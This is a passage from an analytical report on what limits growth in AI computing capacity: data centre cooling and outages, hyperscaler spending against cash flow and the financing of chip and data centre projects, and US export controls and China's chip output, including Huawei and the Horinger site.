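The loss can be larger. Ren and colleagues cite a technology company's figures for Central Europe, where evaporation lowers the peak PUE from 1.35 to 1.10, which would raise the power available for computing by 23%, from about 740 to 910 megawatts. They estimate that the United States could have 10 to 30 gigawatts more computing capacity by 2030 if every data centre built there after 2023 used evaporation than if all of them used dry cooling. They equate this to 15 to 45 million H100s, but that allows only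 about 670 watts for each, less than the chip's own power rating. Including servers and network switches, the capacity would support closer to half that many.

This loss is real, but it depends on the size of the power connection. A site with its own generators could run the same 910 megawatts of computing without water by adding about 230 megawatts of generating capacity. At Patel's top price of $3,500 per kilowatt, that would cost $0.8 billion, or 2.5% of the site's $32 billion price. The 23% gain is also less than three months of growth in yearly additions of AI compute.

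### Warmer coolant

Dry coolers need less supplementary cooling if the chips can take warmer water. In January 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that water could enter the new Vera Rubin racks at 45 °C and that "no water chillers are necessary," as the trade magazine ACHR News reported. Shares in the chiller maker Johnson Controls fell 6.2% the next day, according to Bloomberg's *Data-Center Cooling Stocks Sink After Nvidia CEO’s CES Talk* (2026). But Huang also said that the previous generation, Grace Blackwell, used water at the same temperature, so the option existed before Rubin.

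Many operators have yet to use that option. Zhang and colleagues treat 30 °C as common practice, and at that temperature a dry cooler needs a chiller as well on any warm day. At 45 °C, it can work without one for at least 99.5% of the year (all but 44 hours) on 77% of the world's land. At 49 °C, it can do so in every climate zone they studied, though Abu Dhabi needs 50 °C. If operators adopt these temperatures, much of the summer loss that Ren and colleagues describe should disappear.

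Warmer chips leak more current, however, and so draw more power for the same work. This can make PUE misleading. At a hypothetical site, the computers use 100 megawatts and everything else uses 10, for a PUE of 1.10. If warmer water cuts the 10 to 7 but raises the computers' draw to 104, the PUE improves to 1.07 even though total consumption rises from 110 to 111 megawatts. Zhang and colleagues estimate that, with evaporative cooling, total energy use is lowest with water at 31 °C in Hong Kong and only 21 °C in San Francisco. They used data from current chips and say it is unclear how much Rubin's power rises at 45 °C.

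Data centers will still use some chillers. BTW Media, a technology news site, notes that operators will need heat-rejection equipment for reliability and extreme conditions, and many sites also hold ordinary servers that need cooler air.

### Leaks, redesigns and outages

Nvidia and its suppliers had a lot of trouble with the first very dense racks. Datacenter Dynamics, citing The Information, reported that Blackwell chips overheated in racks of 72 and that Nvidia asked suppliers to change the design several times. SemiAnalysis also described problems in the water-cooling supply chain. Tom's Hardware reported that in 2025 the quick-connect fittings on the coolant lines tended to leak despite factory stress tests. TweakTown's *NVIDIA suppliers solve AI rack issues* says that technical problems disrupted production from the end of 2024 and that suppliers later resolved them. The world's stock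 of AI compute still tripled in 2025, so these faults delayed some deliveries but did not stop growth.

A cooling failure in a running data centre leaves little time to react. If the coolant loop holds 200 litres for each 130-kilowatt rack and stops losing heat, the water warms by 10 degrees in about a minute:

(200 × 4.19 × 10) ÷ 130 ≈ 64 seconds

Several recent cooling failures happened during heat waves. Portsmouth Hospitals University NHS Trust (2026) declared a critical incident on 24 June after several chillers failed, affecting its digital systems and operating theatres. It ended the incident three days later. In July the Amsterdam data centre Qupra lost its cooling as temperatures approached 40 °C, and some customers were offline for 45 to 70 hours, according to News.ru's *Жара в Европе обрушила российские сайты* (2026). The article, which relies on a Telegram channel and a hosting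 executive, also reports that European data centres were designed for summers of 30 to 32 °C and that Qupra's cooling had already failed once in January.

Other failures had little to do with hot weather. In November 2025 staff at a data centre in Illinois failed to drain the cooling towers properly before a freeze, and the markets run by the exchange operator CME stopped for more than 10 hours (Bloomberg's *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says* (2025)). Spare chillers help little in such cases if they share pipes, controls or operating procedures with the main ones (Data Center Frontier's *2025 Data Center Failures*). In May 2026 a cooling failure interrupted Amazon's cloud services in Northern Virginia, according to CRN's *AWS Confirms Data Center Outage Caused By ‘Thermal Event’*. In July a grid fault shut down the cooling at a Google data centre in the Netherlands,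 and the outage lasted almost 15 hours (ServerNews' *Зона недоступности* (2026)).

Such outages are serious for customers but cost little computing time. Even 70 hours offline is only 0.8% of a year.

### Where companies build

Companies mostly haven't favoured cool places with plenty of water, which suggests that cooling doesn't strongly limit their choice of sites. The climate-risk firm First Street says that 79% of the world's data centre capacity faces serious climate threats and puts Northern Virginia in the highest risk category, according to ServerNews' *Британская больница Queen Alexandra объявила о критическом инциденте*, though its measure may include dangers other than heat. *The summer heat is hitting data centers hard* (Hale, 2026) reports that more than half of world capacity is at risk from heat, drought or water stress.

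Water may become more important in choosing sites. Han and colleagues cite a December 2025 study by the consultancy E3, which projects that water will matter more than power within five years. That seems doubtful for AI data centres, because they need electricity but can be cooled without water, sometimes at little extra cost. *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (2026) describes a switch to dry cooling in California that saved 12.9 million litres of water a month and raised total costs by 0.7%.

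At a PUE of 1.145, cooling and electrical losses at the one-gigawatt site use about $77 million of electricity a year, roughly 1% of the site's yearly cost. Cooling therefore mainly makes AI compute more expensive and leads developers to build some projects in towns with more water. It noticeably reduces the total amount of AI compute only where power is already short. A dry-cooled site there may lose a tenth to a fifth of its computing capacity on the hottest days.

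## The case that money runs out first

Buyers must pay for chips, generators and cooling equipment before a site earns anything. Until recently the hyperscalers paid with cash from their older businesses, such as advertising, shopping and office software. People who expect money to be the first limit argue that this cash no longer covers the spending, so compute will stop growing when outside investors stop paying for it. Phillips (2026) writes in *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* that the boom depends on "the continued kindness of capital markets." Investors can change their minds within weeks, while a fab or a power station takes years to build.

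A sponsored article in The Information names capital, not compute, as the main bottleneck. It draws on a panel of executives from companies that rent out AI chips and have to raise money themselves. But one panelist, Lambda's finance chief Charles Fisher, said the difficulty was partly timing, because customers want capacity sooner than anyone can build it.

### Spending overtakes cash flow

A company's free cash flow is its operating cash flow minus its capex. Epoch AI fitted trends to the accounts of Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026. Capex grew about 70% a year and operating cash flow about 23%. At those rates, free cash flow reaches zero after:

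years = ln(operating cash flow ÷ capex) ÷ ln(1.70 ÷ 1.23)

A company that spends half its operating cash flow on capex would be spending all of it in about two years. Epoch AI projected that the five companies' combined capex would overtake their combined operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026.

The companies did spend more than they generated in that quarter. Binance Research counted $230 billion spent and $199 billion generated, according to CryptoPotato's *Big Tech Spent $230B on AI* (2026), which puts the shortfall at $32 billion because of rounding. A crypto exchange's research arm is not an obvious authority on this, but its total is consistent with the company results collected by Yicai and by Fitzgerald (2026) in *Follow the CAPEX*. Oracle's figures in the table are the totals minus the figures for the other four companies.

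| Company | Capex, third quarter of 2026 | Free cash flow | Crossing projected by Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | −$33.5 billion | about mid-2026 |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | −$9.1 billion | early 2027 |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | +$18.6 billion | third quarter of 2028 |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | −$2.1 billion | third quarter of 2027 |
| Oracle | about $20 billion | about −$6 billion | already crossed |

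(Capex for Amazon and Microsoft includes equipment on finance leases, which takes little cash at signing and doesn't reduce free cash flow at once.)

Murugaboopathy (2026) reports in *Big Tech returns smallest share of cash to shareholders in 15 years* that the five companies' capex exceeded their operating cash flow by $14 billion over the first nine months of the year. The companies must therefore still have had a surplus of about $18 billion in the first half. Operating cash flow rose 29% over the nine months, faster than Epoch AI's trend, but capex doubled.

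Alphabet and Meta went into deficit earlier than projected. Alphabet's deficit was partly a one-off, because it paid a $5.2 billion European fine and built up a stock of TPU systems to sell. Amazon's deficit is more persistent: over twelve months it spent $42.4 billion more than its operations brought in, according to *Amazon sinks as AI spending eclipses fastest cloud growth in five years* (2026). Amazon usually collects a lot of cash at the end of the year, so the five companies could return to a surplus for a quarter. But the four largest plan to spend another $232 billion by the end of December, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which relays a Financial Times report.

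All five companies remain profitable despite the negative free cash flow, because the cost of a server counts against profit gradually over its life. They still have to cover the cash shortfall, and they began by cutting share buybacks by 83%, to $13.6 billion in nine months. Further cuts to buybacks can free up little more.

### What continued growth would cost

Amazon plans to spend about $220 billion this year and "meaningfully more" in 2027. Alphabet expects to spend between $195 billion and $205 billion this year and significantly more in 2027. Meta has given no figure for 2027. Fitzgerald thinks these three and Microsoft will probably spend a trillion dollars together. SpaceX, which owns the Colossus data centres, plans to raise its spending from $88 billion this year to $278 billion.

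Analysts expect the growth to stop soon afterwards. In the consensus forecast shown by Vanguard, hyperscaler capex rises from $416 billion in 2025 to $777 billion in 2026 and about $1.1 trillion in 2027, then stays almost flat until 2030. The next table compares this forecast with capex growing 1.9-fold a year, the rate needed for additions of compute to keep growing 2.5-fold a year. The last column shows the five companies' operating cash flow, annualised from the first nine months of 2026 and assumed to grow by 23 to 29% a year.

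| Year | Analyst consensus | Capex growing 1.9-fold | Operating cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $0.78 trillion | $0.78 trillion | $0.72 trillion |
| 2027 | $1.1 trillion | $1.5 trillion | $0.9 trillion |
| 2028 | $1.2 trillion | $2.8 trillion | $1.1–1.2 trillion |
| 2029 | $1.1 trillion | $5.3 trillion | $1.3–1.6 trillion |
| 2030 | $1.2 trillion | $10 trillion | $1.7–2.0 trillion |

The consensus path looks affordable, with a funding gap of about $200 billion in 2027 and companies again able to pay for everything themselves from 2029. Yicai reports that S&P Global Ratings similarly expects six large AI spenders to have negative cash flow in 2026 and 2027 and to recover by 2029. But if capex rises only 3% a year, most of the growth in compute would have to come from better chips. With performance per dollar improving about 1.3-fold a year, the amount of compute added annually would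 grow roughly 1.35-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold.

Staying on the trend would leave a gap of about $1.6 trillion in 2028 alone, more than twice the five companies' total debt today. The case for a money limit is therefore much stronger for 2028 and later than for 2027.

Analysts have so far been too cautious. FactSet (2026) notes that they have repeatedly raised their estimates and moved the peak in growth further out. In July it reported spending estimates of more than $900 billion for fiscal 2028, a quarter less than the consensus that Vanguard shows, though the two may count leases differently. The analysts also forecast flat spending on the assumption that most of the building will be finished by then, not that nobody will lend.

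### Where the outside money comes from

When a company issues a bond, it has to repay the lenders whatever happens to AI. Its shareholders lose first, and the bondholders lose only if the whole company can't pay. FactSet estimates that new debt equalled 9% of the five companies' capex in fiscal 2024 and 32% in the year to mid-2026. Together they owe about $700 billion. Each company except Oracle owes roughly one year's earnings before interest, tax and depreciation, or less. Oracle borrowed heavily to build for OpenAI, and in July S&P cut its credit rating to BBB−, the lowest investment-grade rating.

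Companies never have to repay money raised by selling new shares, so all shareholders, old and new, bear the loss. Alphabet announced share sales of $84.75 billion in June, though about $40 billion of that mainly covers taxes on employees' share awards. In October Meta announced a plan to raise $97.5 billion in equity, according to Reuters' *Meta eyes record $97.5 billion equity raise to fund AI infrastructure push* (2026). It priced about $37.5 billion immediately and plans to sell the remaining $60 billion gradually from 2027.

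Leases let a hyperscaler use a data centre that someone else paid to build. The hyperscaler owes rent until the lease ends, even if it no longer needs the building, and the owner bears any loss after that. FactSet puts the five companies' lease-related commitments at about $820 billion, none of which appears yet as debt in their accounts. Oracle has signed leases of 15 to 19 years, about three times the likely useful life of the chips inside.

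Developers often set up a separate company, called a special purpose vehicle (SPV), to own a single project. The SPV borrows against its future rent, and if the rent stops, its lenders usually have a claim only on the project. Meta will rent the buildings of two such projects, in Louisiana and Texas, from 2028 and 2029. It owns 20% of the projects, which should cost $41 billion in total, so its partners and their lenders provide about $33 billion.

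An SPV can also own chips and borrow against them. An affiliate of the investment firm Apollo will buy chips and servers and lease them to SpaceX, in a deal with payments of about $40 billion. If a tenant stops paying, lenders can sell the chips. But they would probably have to sell in a slump, when many others were selling too and the chips were worth least.

Suppliers also help to pay for what they sell. Nvidia is buying $3 billion of Meta's new shares, and others guarantee part of their customers' debt. In a slump, a supplier that had guaranteed debt would both lose orders and have to honour its guarantees. Cloud companies face a similar risk from the labs they own stakes in. Amazon (2026) reported a net profit of $62.6 billion for the second quarter, which included a pre-tax gain of $53.4 billion, mainly from its investments in Anthropic. Anthropic is also one of Amazon's cloud customers,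 so trouble at Anthropic would reduce both Amazon's cloud revenue and the value of its stake.

The companies can't cut their spending quickly. At the end of September, Alphabet had committed to $924 billion of future purchases, almost five times its capex for this year, and Meta had committed to about $825 billion. If investors lose patience in 2027, much of that year's spending will already be under contract.

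### What a gigawatt costs per year

Nvidia's Jensen Huang says a gigawatt of AI capacity can cost as much as $50 billion, the same figure that Patel uses for a Rubin site. Suppose the owner borrows all of it and repays the loan in equal yearly amounts over the useful life of the site. Each payment first covers the interest due, and the rest reduces the debt. The yearly payment is:

payment = cost × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^(−n))

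where r is the interest rate and n the number of years.

| Interest rate | Useful life | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 years | $11.5 billion |
| 10% | 5 years | $13.2 billion |
| 15% | 5 years | $14.9 billion |
| 10% | 3 years | $20.1 billion |

Raising the interest rate from 10% to 15% adds 13% to the yearly cost, but shortening the chips' useful life from five years to three adds 52%. How soon the chips become obsolete therefore matters more to an investor in AI data centres than the interest rate does.

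The table is too pessimistic because it assumes the whole site wears out with its chips. About 65% of Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter went on servers and networks, and 35% on data centres. If the $50 billion splits the same way and the buildings last 20 years, the site costs $10.6 billion a year at 10% with five-year chips, and still costs over 40% more, $15.1 billion, with three-year chips.

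Nobody knows yet how long the current chips will stay useful. Alphabet generally writes off servers over six years, but the investor Michael Burry argues that three or four is more realistic. FactSet expects the hyperscalers to spend about $380 billion on processors and servers in 2026, which would add $63 billion a year to their costs if they write it off over six years and $127 billion if they do so over three. So far, older Nvidia chips still rent and resell at high prices, which supports the longer estimate, but a glut of compute could make them unprofitable to run.

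Shorter equipment lives would also raise the cost of maintaining existing computing capacity. Servers and processors have grown from about 43% of capex in 2022 to about 60%, so a growing share of each year's spending will eventually go on replacing worn-out or obsolete equipment.

### What a gigawatt earns

If the $50 billion site is paid off over five years at 10% interest, it costs about $14 billion a year, including $0.77 billion for electricity. The labs' revenue eventually has to cover much of this.

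OpenAI had unaudited annualised revenue of more than $25 billion by February 2026, and Epoch AI estimates that its computers used 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. That is about $13 billion of revenue per gigawatt, slightly less than the yearly cost of $14 billion per gigawatt, but OpenAI's older chips probably cost less. At the New Carlisle site's upfront cost of $32 billion per gigawatt, the yearly cost would be about $9 billion per gigawatt.

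In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had $16.3 billion in revenue and spent $8.95 billion on compute, or $1.82 of revenue for each dollar of compute, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). The figures come from the prospectus for its stock market listing, published in October, and half-year figures in a prospectus are normally unaudited. Anthropic doesn't disclose how many gigawatts of computing capacity it uses. If it pays about $14 billion a year for each gigawatt, its annual revenue is about $25 billion per gigawatt.

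Anthropic spent only $2.4 billion of its costs on serving customers, and most of the remaining compute went to training and research. Dividing revenue by the serving cost alone gives about $96 billion per gigawatt, which is close to the $100 billion that Holbrook and colleagues claim. It is also about four times the figure for Anthropic's whole fleet.

Fees to partners and marketing take another 19% of Anthropic's revenue, which leaves about $20 billion per gigawatt. That covers the yearly cost with five-year chips, but with three-year chips there would be nothing left for staff. Anthropic made its first operating profit, close to $1 billion, in the second quarter, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build* (2026). (Its net loss of $80.7 billion for the half-year consists mostly of an accounting charge, which arose because the company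 had become more valuable.)

Anthropic's future payments will be much larger. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest compute deals with stated amounts will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers have delivered everything. Anthropic's second-quarter revenue was equivalent to $46 billion a year. If revenue stayed at that level, it would be $57 billion a year less than the cost of these deals alone.

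Estimates of Anthropic's total computing commitments range from $518 billion to $807 billion. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) explains that the higher figure includes spending that Anthropic may never have to make. The lower figure comes from an earlier confidential prospectus, and Anthropic would owe about 80% of it even if it didn't use the capacity. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers have made no such promises. About 80% of its revenue depends on how much customers use its models each month, and two customers provide about a fifth of revenue, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Boasts $16B In H1 Sales Despite $80.7B Net Loss* (2026).

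### How Anthropic financed more than a gigawatt

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic as a counterexample. In November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion, the company announced $50 billion of investment in American data centres. Investors have since lent almost that much, and they agreed to many of the loans before Anthropic's revenue jumped in spring 2026.

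One set of loans pays for the chips:

1. Anthropic agreed to lease more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU systems for five years.
2. An SPV called AI XPV Platform arranged to borrow $34.5 billion from investors led by Apollo. It buys the systems and leases them to Anthropic.
3. Investors hand over the money in about 16 stages as the systems arrive, so they never lend much more than the delivered hardware cost.
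4. Anthropic's rent pays the interest and repays the debt.
5. Broadcom, which profits from every TPU sold, guarantees $30 billion of the debt, up to a reported maximum of $29 billion in payments.

The SPV divides its debt into three tranches, groups of lenders with different rights.

| Tranche | Amount | Interest rate | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 point above US government bonds | Broadcom |
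| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Broadcom |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | none |

Suppose Anthropic stopped paying while the SPV still owed the full $34.5 billion, and the systems sold for $14 billion. The A lenders would receive the full $14 billion and another $16 billion from Broadcom, and the B lenders would lose everything. Broadcom can take over the lease instead of selling the systems.

A second set of loans, about $15.2 billion borrowed by five project companies, pays for data centre buildings with 1.43 gigawatts of IT power. The cloud company Fluidstack will rent them and supply the capacity to Anthropic, and Google covers part of the loss if Fluidstack stops paying. At one site, Lake Mariner, the developer TeraWulf has promised to pay to finish the buildings. Fluidstack then rents them for at least ten years, and Google received rights to TeraWulf shares in return for its guarantee. Lenders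 still charge 7.75% interest there, probably because construction could run late and Google's support is limited.

The loans total about $45 billion per gigawatt, close to Huang's estimate for the whole site. Anthropic obtained the capacity without raising the purchase price itself. Epoch AI's analysis concludes that money is unlikely to be the immediate limit, since a lab with several times the revenue should be able to finance much more. Anthropic's annualised revenue passed $47 billion in May. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone want to use the same arrangement for more than 20 gigawatts by 2028.

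The case study shows that a lab doesn't need large profits to get a gigawatt, but it is weaker evidence about whether investors trust the labs. With Broadcom's guarantee of up to $29 billion, the A lenders get their $30 billion back as long as the chips fetch $1 billion and Broadcom stays solvent. Only the B lenders, who provided 13% of the money, depend on Anthropic and its chips. If every gigawatt needed the same support, 20 gigawatts would require guarantees of about $580 billion, though the total would be somewhat lower in practice because the guarantees shrink as the labs pay. Google now has negative free cash flow too. How far the arrangement can grow therefore depends largely on how much risk a few suppliers will take.

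The interest rate is a smaller obstacle. A $50 billion site financed over five years would cost $12.7 billion a year at 8.5% interest, compared with $11.8 billion at 5.75%. A lab with Anthropic's present revenue per gigawatt could afford the difference if it found enough lenders willing to lend without a guarantee.

### The share fall of October 2026

Investors became much more sceptical in the autumn of 2026. Meta's shares fell 7% after its results on October 21, and a week later Alphabet's fell 12.6%, their largest one-day drop. The Nasdaq 100 lost more than 5.8% during October, or over $2 trillion in market value, according to *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* (Financial Express, 2026). Prices also fell for reasons other than AI spending, including disappointing advertising sales at Alphabet and Amazon.

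Companies could still raise money, though. Meta launched its share sale four days after its shares fell, and the next day it increased the main offering from $22.5 billion to $25 billion. Apollo's $40 billion deal with SpaceX became public the same week. By mid-October companies had issued about $419 billion of AI-related dollar bonds in 2026, around 90% more than in all of 2025. But investor demand shows signs of weakening. Buyers ordered 2.5 times as many bonds as Amazon offered in a recent $25 billion sale, down from 3.2 times in March.

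Microsoft spent about $5 billion less than planned in the third quarter only because outside suppliers delivered data centre capacity late, not because it was short of money.

Smaller companies are in a weaker position. Shares in CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN, which rent out AI computing capacity, fell more than 30% in October as investors worried about their debts. Such companies can still borrow if a stronger one backs them. Meta, for example, has promised to buy any computing capacity that Nebius can't sell to others. Cautious investors may therefore stop some of these companies from building while the hyperscalers continue.

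By November 9 the shares of Meta, Amazon and Alphabet had recovered strongly. *Die Schwäche der AI-Aktien wird zur Stärke der Mag 7* (2026) links the recovery to hopes that scepticism about AI will reduce the pressure to invest and leave these companies with more free cash. If so, shareholders are now rewarding restraint, which could slow the growth of compute even if no lender refuses a loan.

Anthropic aims to list its shares in the week of November 16 and could raise as much as $100 billion, slightly less than the average annual payments on its five largest compute deals.

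## How export controls and tariffs redirect computing

Some companies can afford AI chips but can't buy them because the United States restricts their sale. Since October 2022, American chip designers have needed a licence to sell their most advanced accelerators to China. Other rules keep China from buying the machines and memory it would need to make equally good chips. These controls have greatly reduced the compute that Chinese companies have, but they have reduced the world's total by much less, since other buyers take the chips that China can't get.

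### Thresholds, destinations and tools

The US Commerce Department rates chips by total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × length of the numbers in bits

An H100 scores 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800. A chip that scores 4,800 or more needs a licence for export to China. So do some slower chips with high performance for their area, because a buyer could otherwise get around the limit by linking many small chips.

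US export rules for chips depend on the destination as much as on the chip. Buyers in closely allied countries need no licence. Buyers in the Gulf states need one and have a fair chance of getting it. The Commerce Department used to refuse almost every application for China. The rules also cover the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies.

Separate controls apply to chipmaking machines and HBM. The Netherlands has never let ASML ship an EUV machine to China, and since 2023 it and Japan have also restricted some older equipment. Chinese factories can still buy certain machines that print with deep ultraviolet light (DUV), which has a longer wavelength than EUV. Since December 2024, American controls have also covered HBM, including HBM made in South Korea.

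| Date | American decision | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for fast chips with fast links, and for advanced chipmaking tools | Nvidia sold China the A800 and H800, which have slower links |
| October 2023 | New limits based on TPP and performance per area | Nvidia designed the H20, with a TPP of 2,368 |
| December 2024 | Controls on HBM and more types of tools | Chinese firms had already stockpiled more than 10 million HBM stacks |
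| April 2025 | Licence requirement for the H20 | Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion |
| August 2025 | H20 licences in return for 15% of the revenue | Beijing discouraged companies from buying it |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review of applications for the H200 | Very few sales |

A plan from January 2025 to cap chip exports to most other countries never took effect, and the Trump administration withdrew it that May.

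The H20 exposed a weakness in the export thresholds. Total processing performance (TPP) measures arithmetic but not memory, and the H20 had more memory bandwidth than the H100. The chip was slow at training but good at generating tokens.

The H200 has the same processor as the H100 and more memory. To sell it to China, exporters must show that American buyers don't lose out, and Chinese customers must set up compliance procedures and let independent US laboratories test the chips, according to ServerNews. In July 2026 US officials said that H200 exports to China had been minimal. ITPro's *Huawei is positioning itself as a viable alternative* (2026) also reports no new supply of advanced Nvidia or AMD chips. Beijing is partly responsible, because its regulators have told state-funded data centres to use only domestic chips, according to a Reuters report cited in Heffernan's *Sanctions are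 splitting the AI chip market in two*.

### What Huawei can make

Huawei designs the Ascend series, China's leading accelerators. SMIC, the country's leading chip foundry, now makes most of their processors. Without EUV, SMIC must expose the same layer several times with DUV light to print fine patterns, which takes longer and causes more errors. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin.

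Huawei has responded by making its dies smaller. The 910C, its main chip of 2025, has two dies of about 6.65 square centimetres, and the new 950 has two of about 4. If SMIC had 0.2 defects per square centimetre, 26% of the larger dies and 45% of the smaller ones would work. Smaller dies also limit the chip's speed, and the 950 does about half as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, a chip from 2022.

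Estimates of Huawei's past output agree well. SemiAnalysis counted 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025, and Epoch AI puts 2025 at 800,000. For 2026 Epoch AI estimates 1.5 million, which it derived from the memory available for each type of chip:

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory than HBM, probably Chinese |
| 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
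| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Together these chips amount to 880,000 H100e. Nvidia should ship about 23 million H100e in the same year, so Huawei's output would be less than 4% of Nvidia's, or at most 6% at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals.

Only one in six of these chips has Chinese HBM, and the stockpile of foreign HBM should run out this year. If Huawei relied entirely on Chinese HBM, Epoch AI expects it would make only about 1 million H100e in 2028, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output. That may be too pessimistic, because Huawei probably plans to keep making chips without HBM, which account for half of this year's output. Its latest roadmap, as listed in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, includes a 960PR for late 2027 with much lower memory bandwidth than the 960DT. On optimistic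 assumptions about Chinese memory factories, Epoch AI thinks Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100e a year by 2030, still less than Nvidia ships now.

### The Horinger site

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest in China. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated its compute for Epoch AI in four steps:

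1. They bought satellite images and looked for cooling equipment on the roofs. They left out the northern buildings, which had too little of it for AI chips, and kept four others.
2. From the type, size and number of the cooling units, they calculated how much heat the four buildings could remove. This gave room for 286 megawatts of IT power.
3. They looked for signs of operation, such as water vapour over a cooling tower or the coloured ghost images that moving fans leave in a photograph. Three of the four buildings appeared to be running.
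4. They assumed that the buildings held chips that Huawei had sold about four months before each one opened, and that about 76% of the racks were in use.

Horinger has an estimated 105,000 Huawei 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs, which together equal about 81,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). This is roughly 7% of the 1.1 million H100e at Colossus 2, the SpaceX site in Tennessee. The 90% confidence interval for Horinger is 36,000 to 141,000 H100e, or 3 to 13% of Colossus 2, though these percentages don't account for error in the Colossus 2 figure.

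The power estimate seems sound. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports two cross-checks, a 304-megawatt substation and 230 megawatts of backup generators. The chip estimate is weaker because satellite images can't show what is in the racks. If some racks held Nvidia chips, the true figure would be higher.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the Horinger site's IT power now in use at 170 megawatts and its cost at $6.4 billion. Scaled up to a gigawatt of IT power, the site would have about 480,000 H100e and cost $38 billion. Colossus 2 has 946 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), and almost 1.2 million H100e per gigawatt. Horinger therefore gets about 40% as much compute as Colossus 2 from the same electricity. Each H100e at Horinger cost about $79,000, compared with $50,000 at New Carlisle.

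Horinger alone can't represent all of China. Cottier and Bye searched widely and found only two Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed it, but Epoch AI also lists an Alibaba site at Zhangbei with 130,000 H100e in January 2026. All of these sites are far smaller than the leading American ones.

Chip supply is a useful check on reports of bigger Chinese projects. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia, according to a Bloomberg report cited by TechNode (2026). That is half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make this year, and would equal about 80,000 H100e, the same as Horinger. Tom's Hardware reports that Z.ai, another Chinese developer, has finished a one-gigawatt data centre that uses only Chinese chips and has switched part of it on. Filling it at Horinger's ratio would take more than half of Huawei's 2026 output, so most of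 the racks are probably still empty.

### Renting, smuggling and building abroad

The controls cover the sale of a chip but generally not its use over the internet. A Chinese company that can't buy an Nvidia chip can rent one from a data centre in Malaysia, and that data centre needs no licence to buy it if its owner isn't Chinese.

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that favours tighter controls, estimates that Chinese companies are renting about 1 million H100e abroad this year and will rent 2.8 million by the end of 2027. It puts China's total at 4.6 million H100e now and 8.8 million in 2027, about 65% of it American-designed chips, according to ServerNews. That would be about 5.7 million H100e of American-designed chips. If all the rented chips are American designs, about 2.9 million H100e of them would be inside China by then, some bought legally and the rest smuggled.

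Smugglers typically order servers through a company in a third country and then ship them on. Nobody has a reliable count of these servers. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* put China's compute at about 2.8 million H100e earlier in 2026, including smuggled and rented chips, but described the estimate as reliable only to within an order of magnitude. It named smuggling and remote access as the main uncertainties.

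China's own figure is of the same order of magnitude. 24 часа's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса* (2026) reports that an official at a Chinese computing conference put the country's AI compute at 2,592 exaflops (1 exaflop is 10¹⁸ operations per second) in September 2026. That equals 2.6 million H100e if the figure refers to 16-bit operations, or 1.3 million if it refers to 8-bit operations. The reported total was up 146% in a year, or about 2.5-fold, close to the 2.6-fold growth of the world stock. If the official figure is right, the controls have left China with much less compute than the United States but haven't kept its stock from growing about as fast as the world's.

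Renting also moves construction to new places. Epoch AI's site list shows DayOne's Nusajaya campus in Malaysia at 280,000 H100e in April 2026 and due to reach 490,000 in October, six times Horinger's capacity. Oracle has 84,000 H100e in Batam, Indonesia. The list doesn't include either site's users, so it is unknown how much of this capacity serves Chinese companies. American developers build abroad too. OpenAI's campus in the United Arab Emirates should reach 2 million H100e in 2028, if the US government keeps approving the chip exports.

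### Do the controls hold China back?

The Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign policy institute, argues that selling 3 million H200s to China in 2026 would give the country more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. Epoch AI's figures support this. An H200 is equivalent to about one H100, so 3 million would equal more than three years of Huawei's output at this year's rate.

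Critics reply that the controls create a protected market for Huawei. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) links the controls to faster chip production in China and argues that scarcity probably prompted many of the efficient methods Chinese labs have published. Jensen Huang says China already has enough compute for frontier AI because it makes 60% of the world's mainstream chips and can use four or ten times as many chips where energy is cheap. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* objects that such a count includes the chips in cars and washing machines, which can't run large AI models.

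Chinese chipmaking has advanced under the controls. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that Huawei's Ascend 910B was faster than its predecessor even though SMIC made it in China, but the gain was smaller than advertised. Huawei's shipments roughly tripled between 2024 and 2026. DeepSeek has switched from Nvidia to Ascend, and Z.ai says it trained its GLM-5.2 model entirely on Ascend chips. As more developers use these chips, they report faults, which helps Huawei improve its software.

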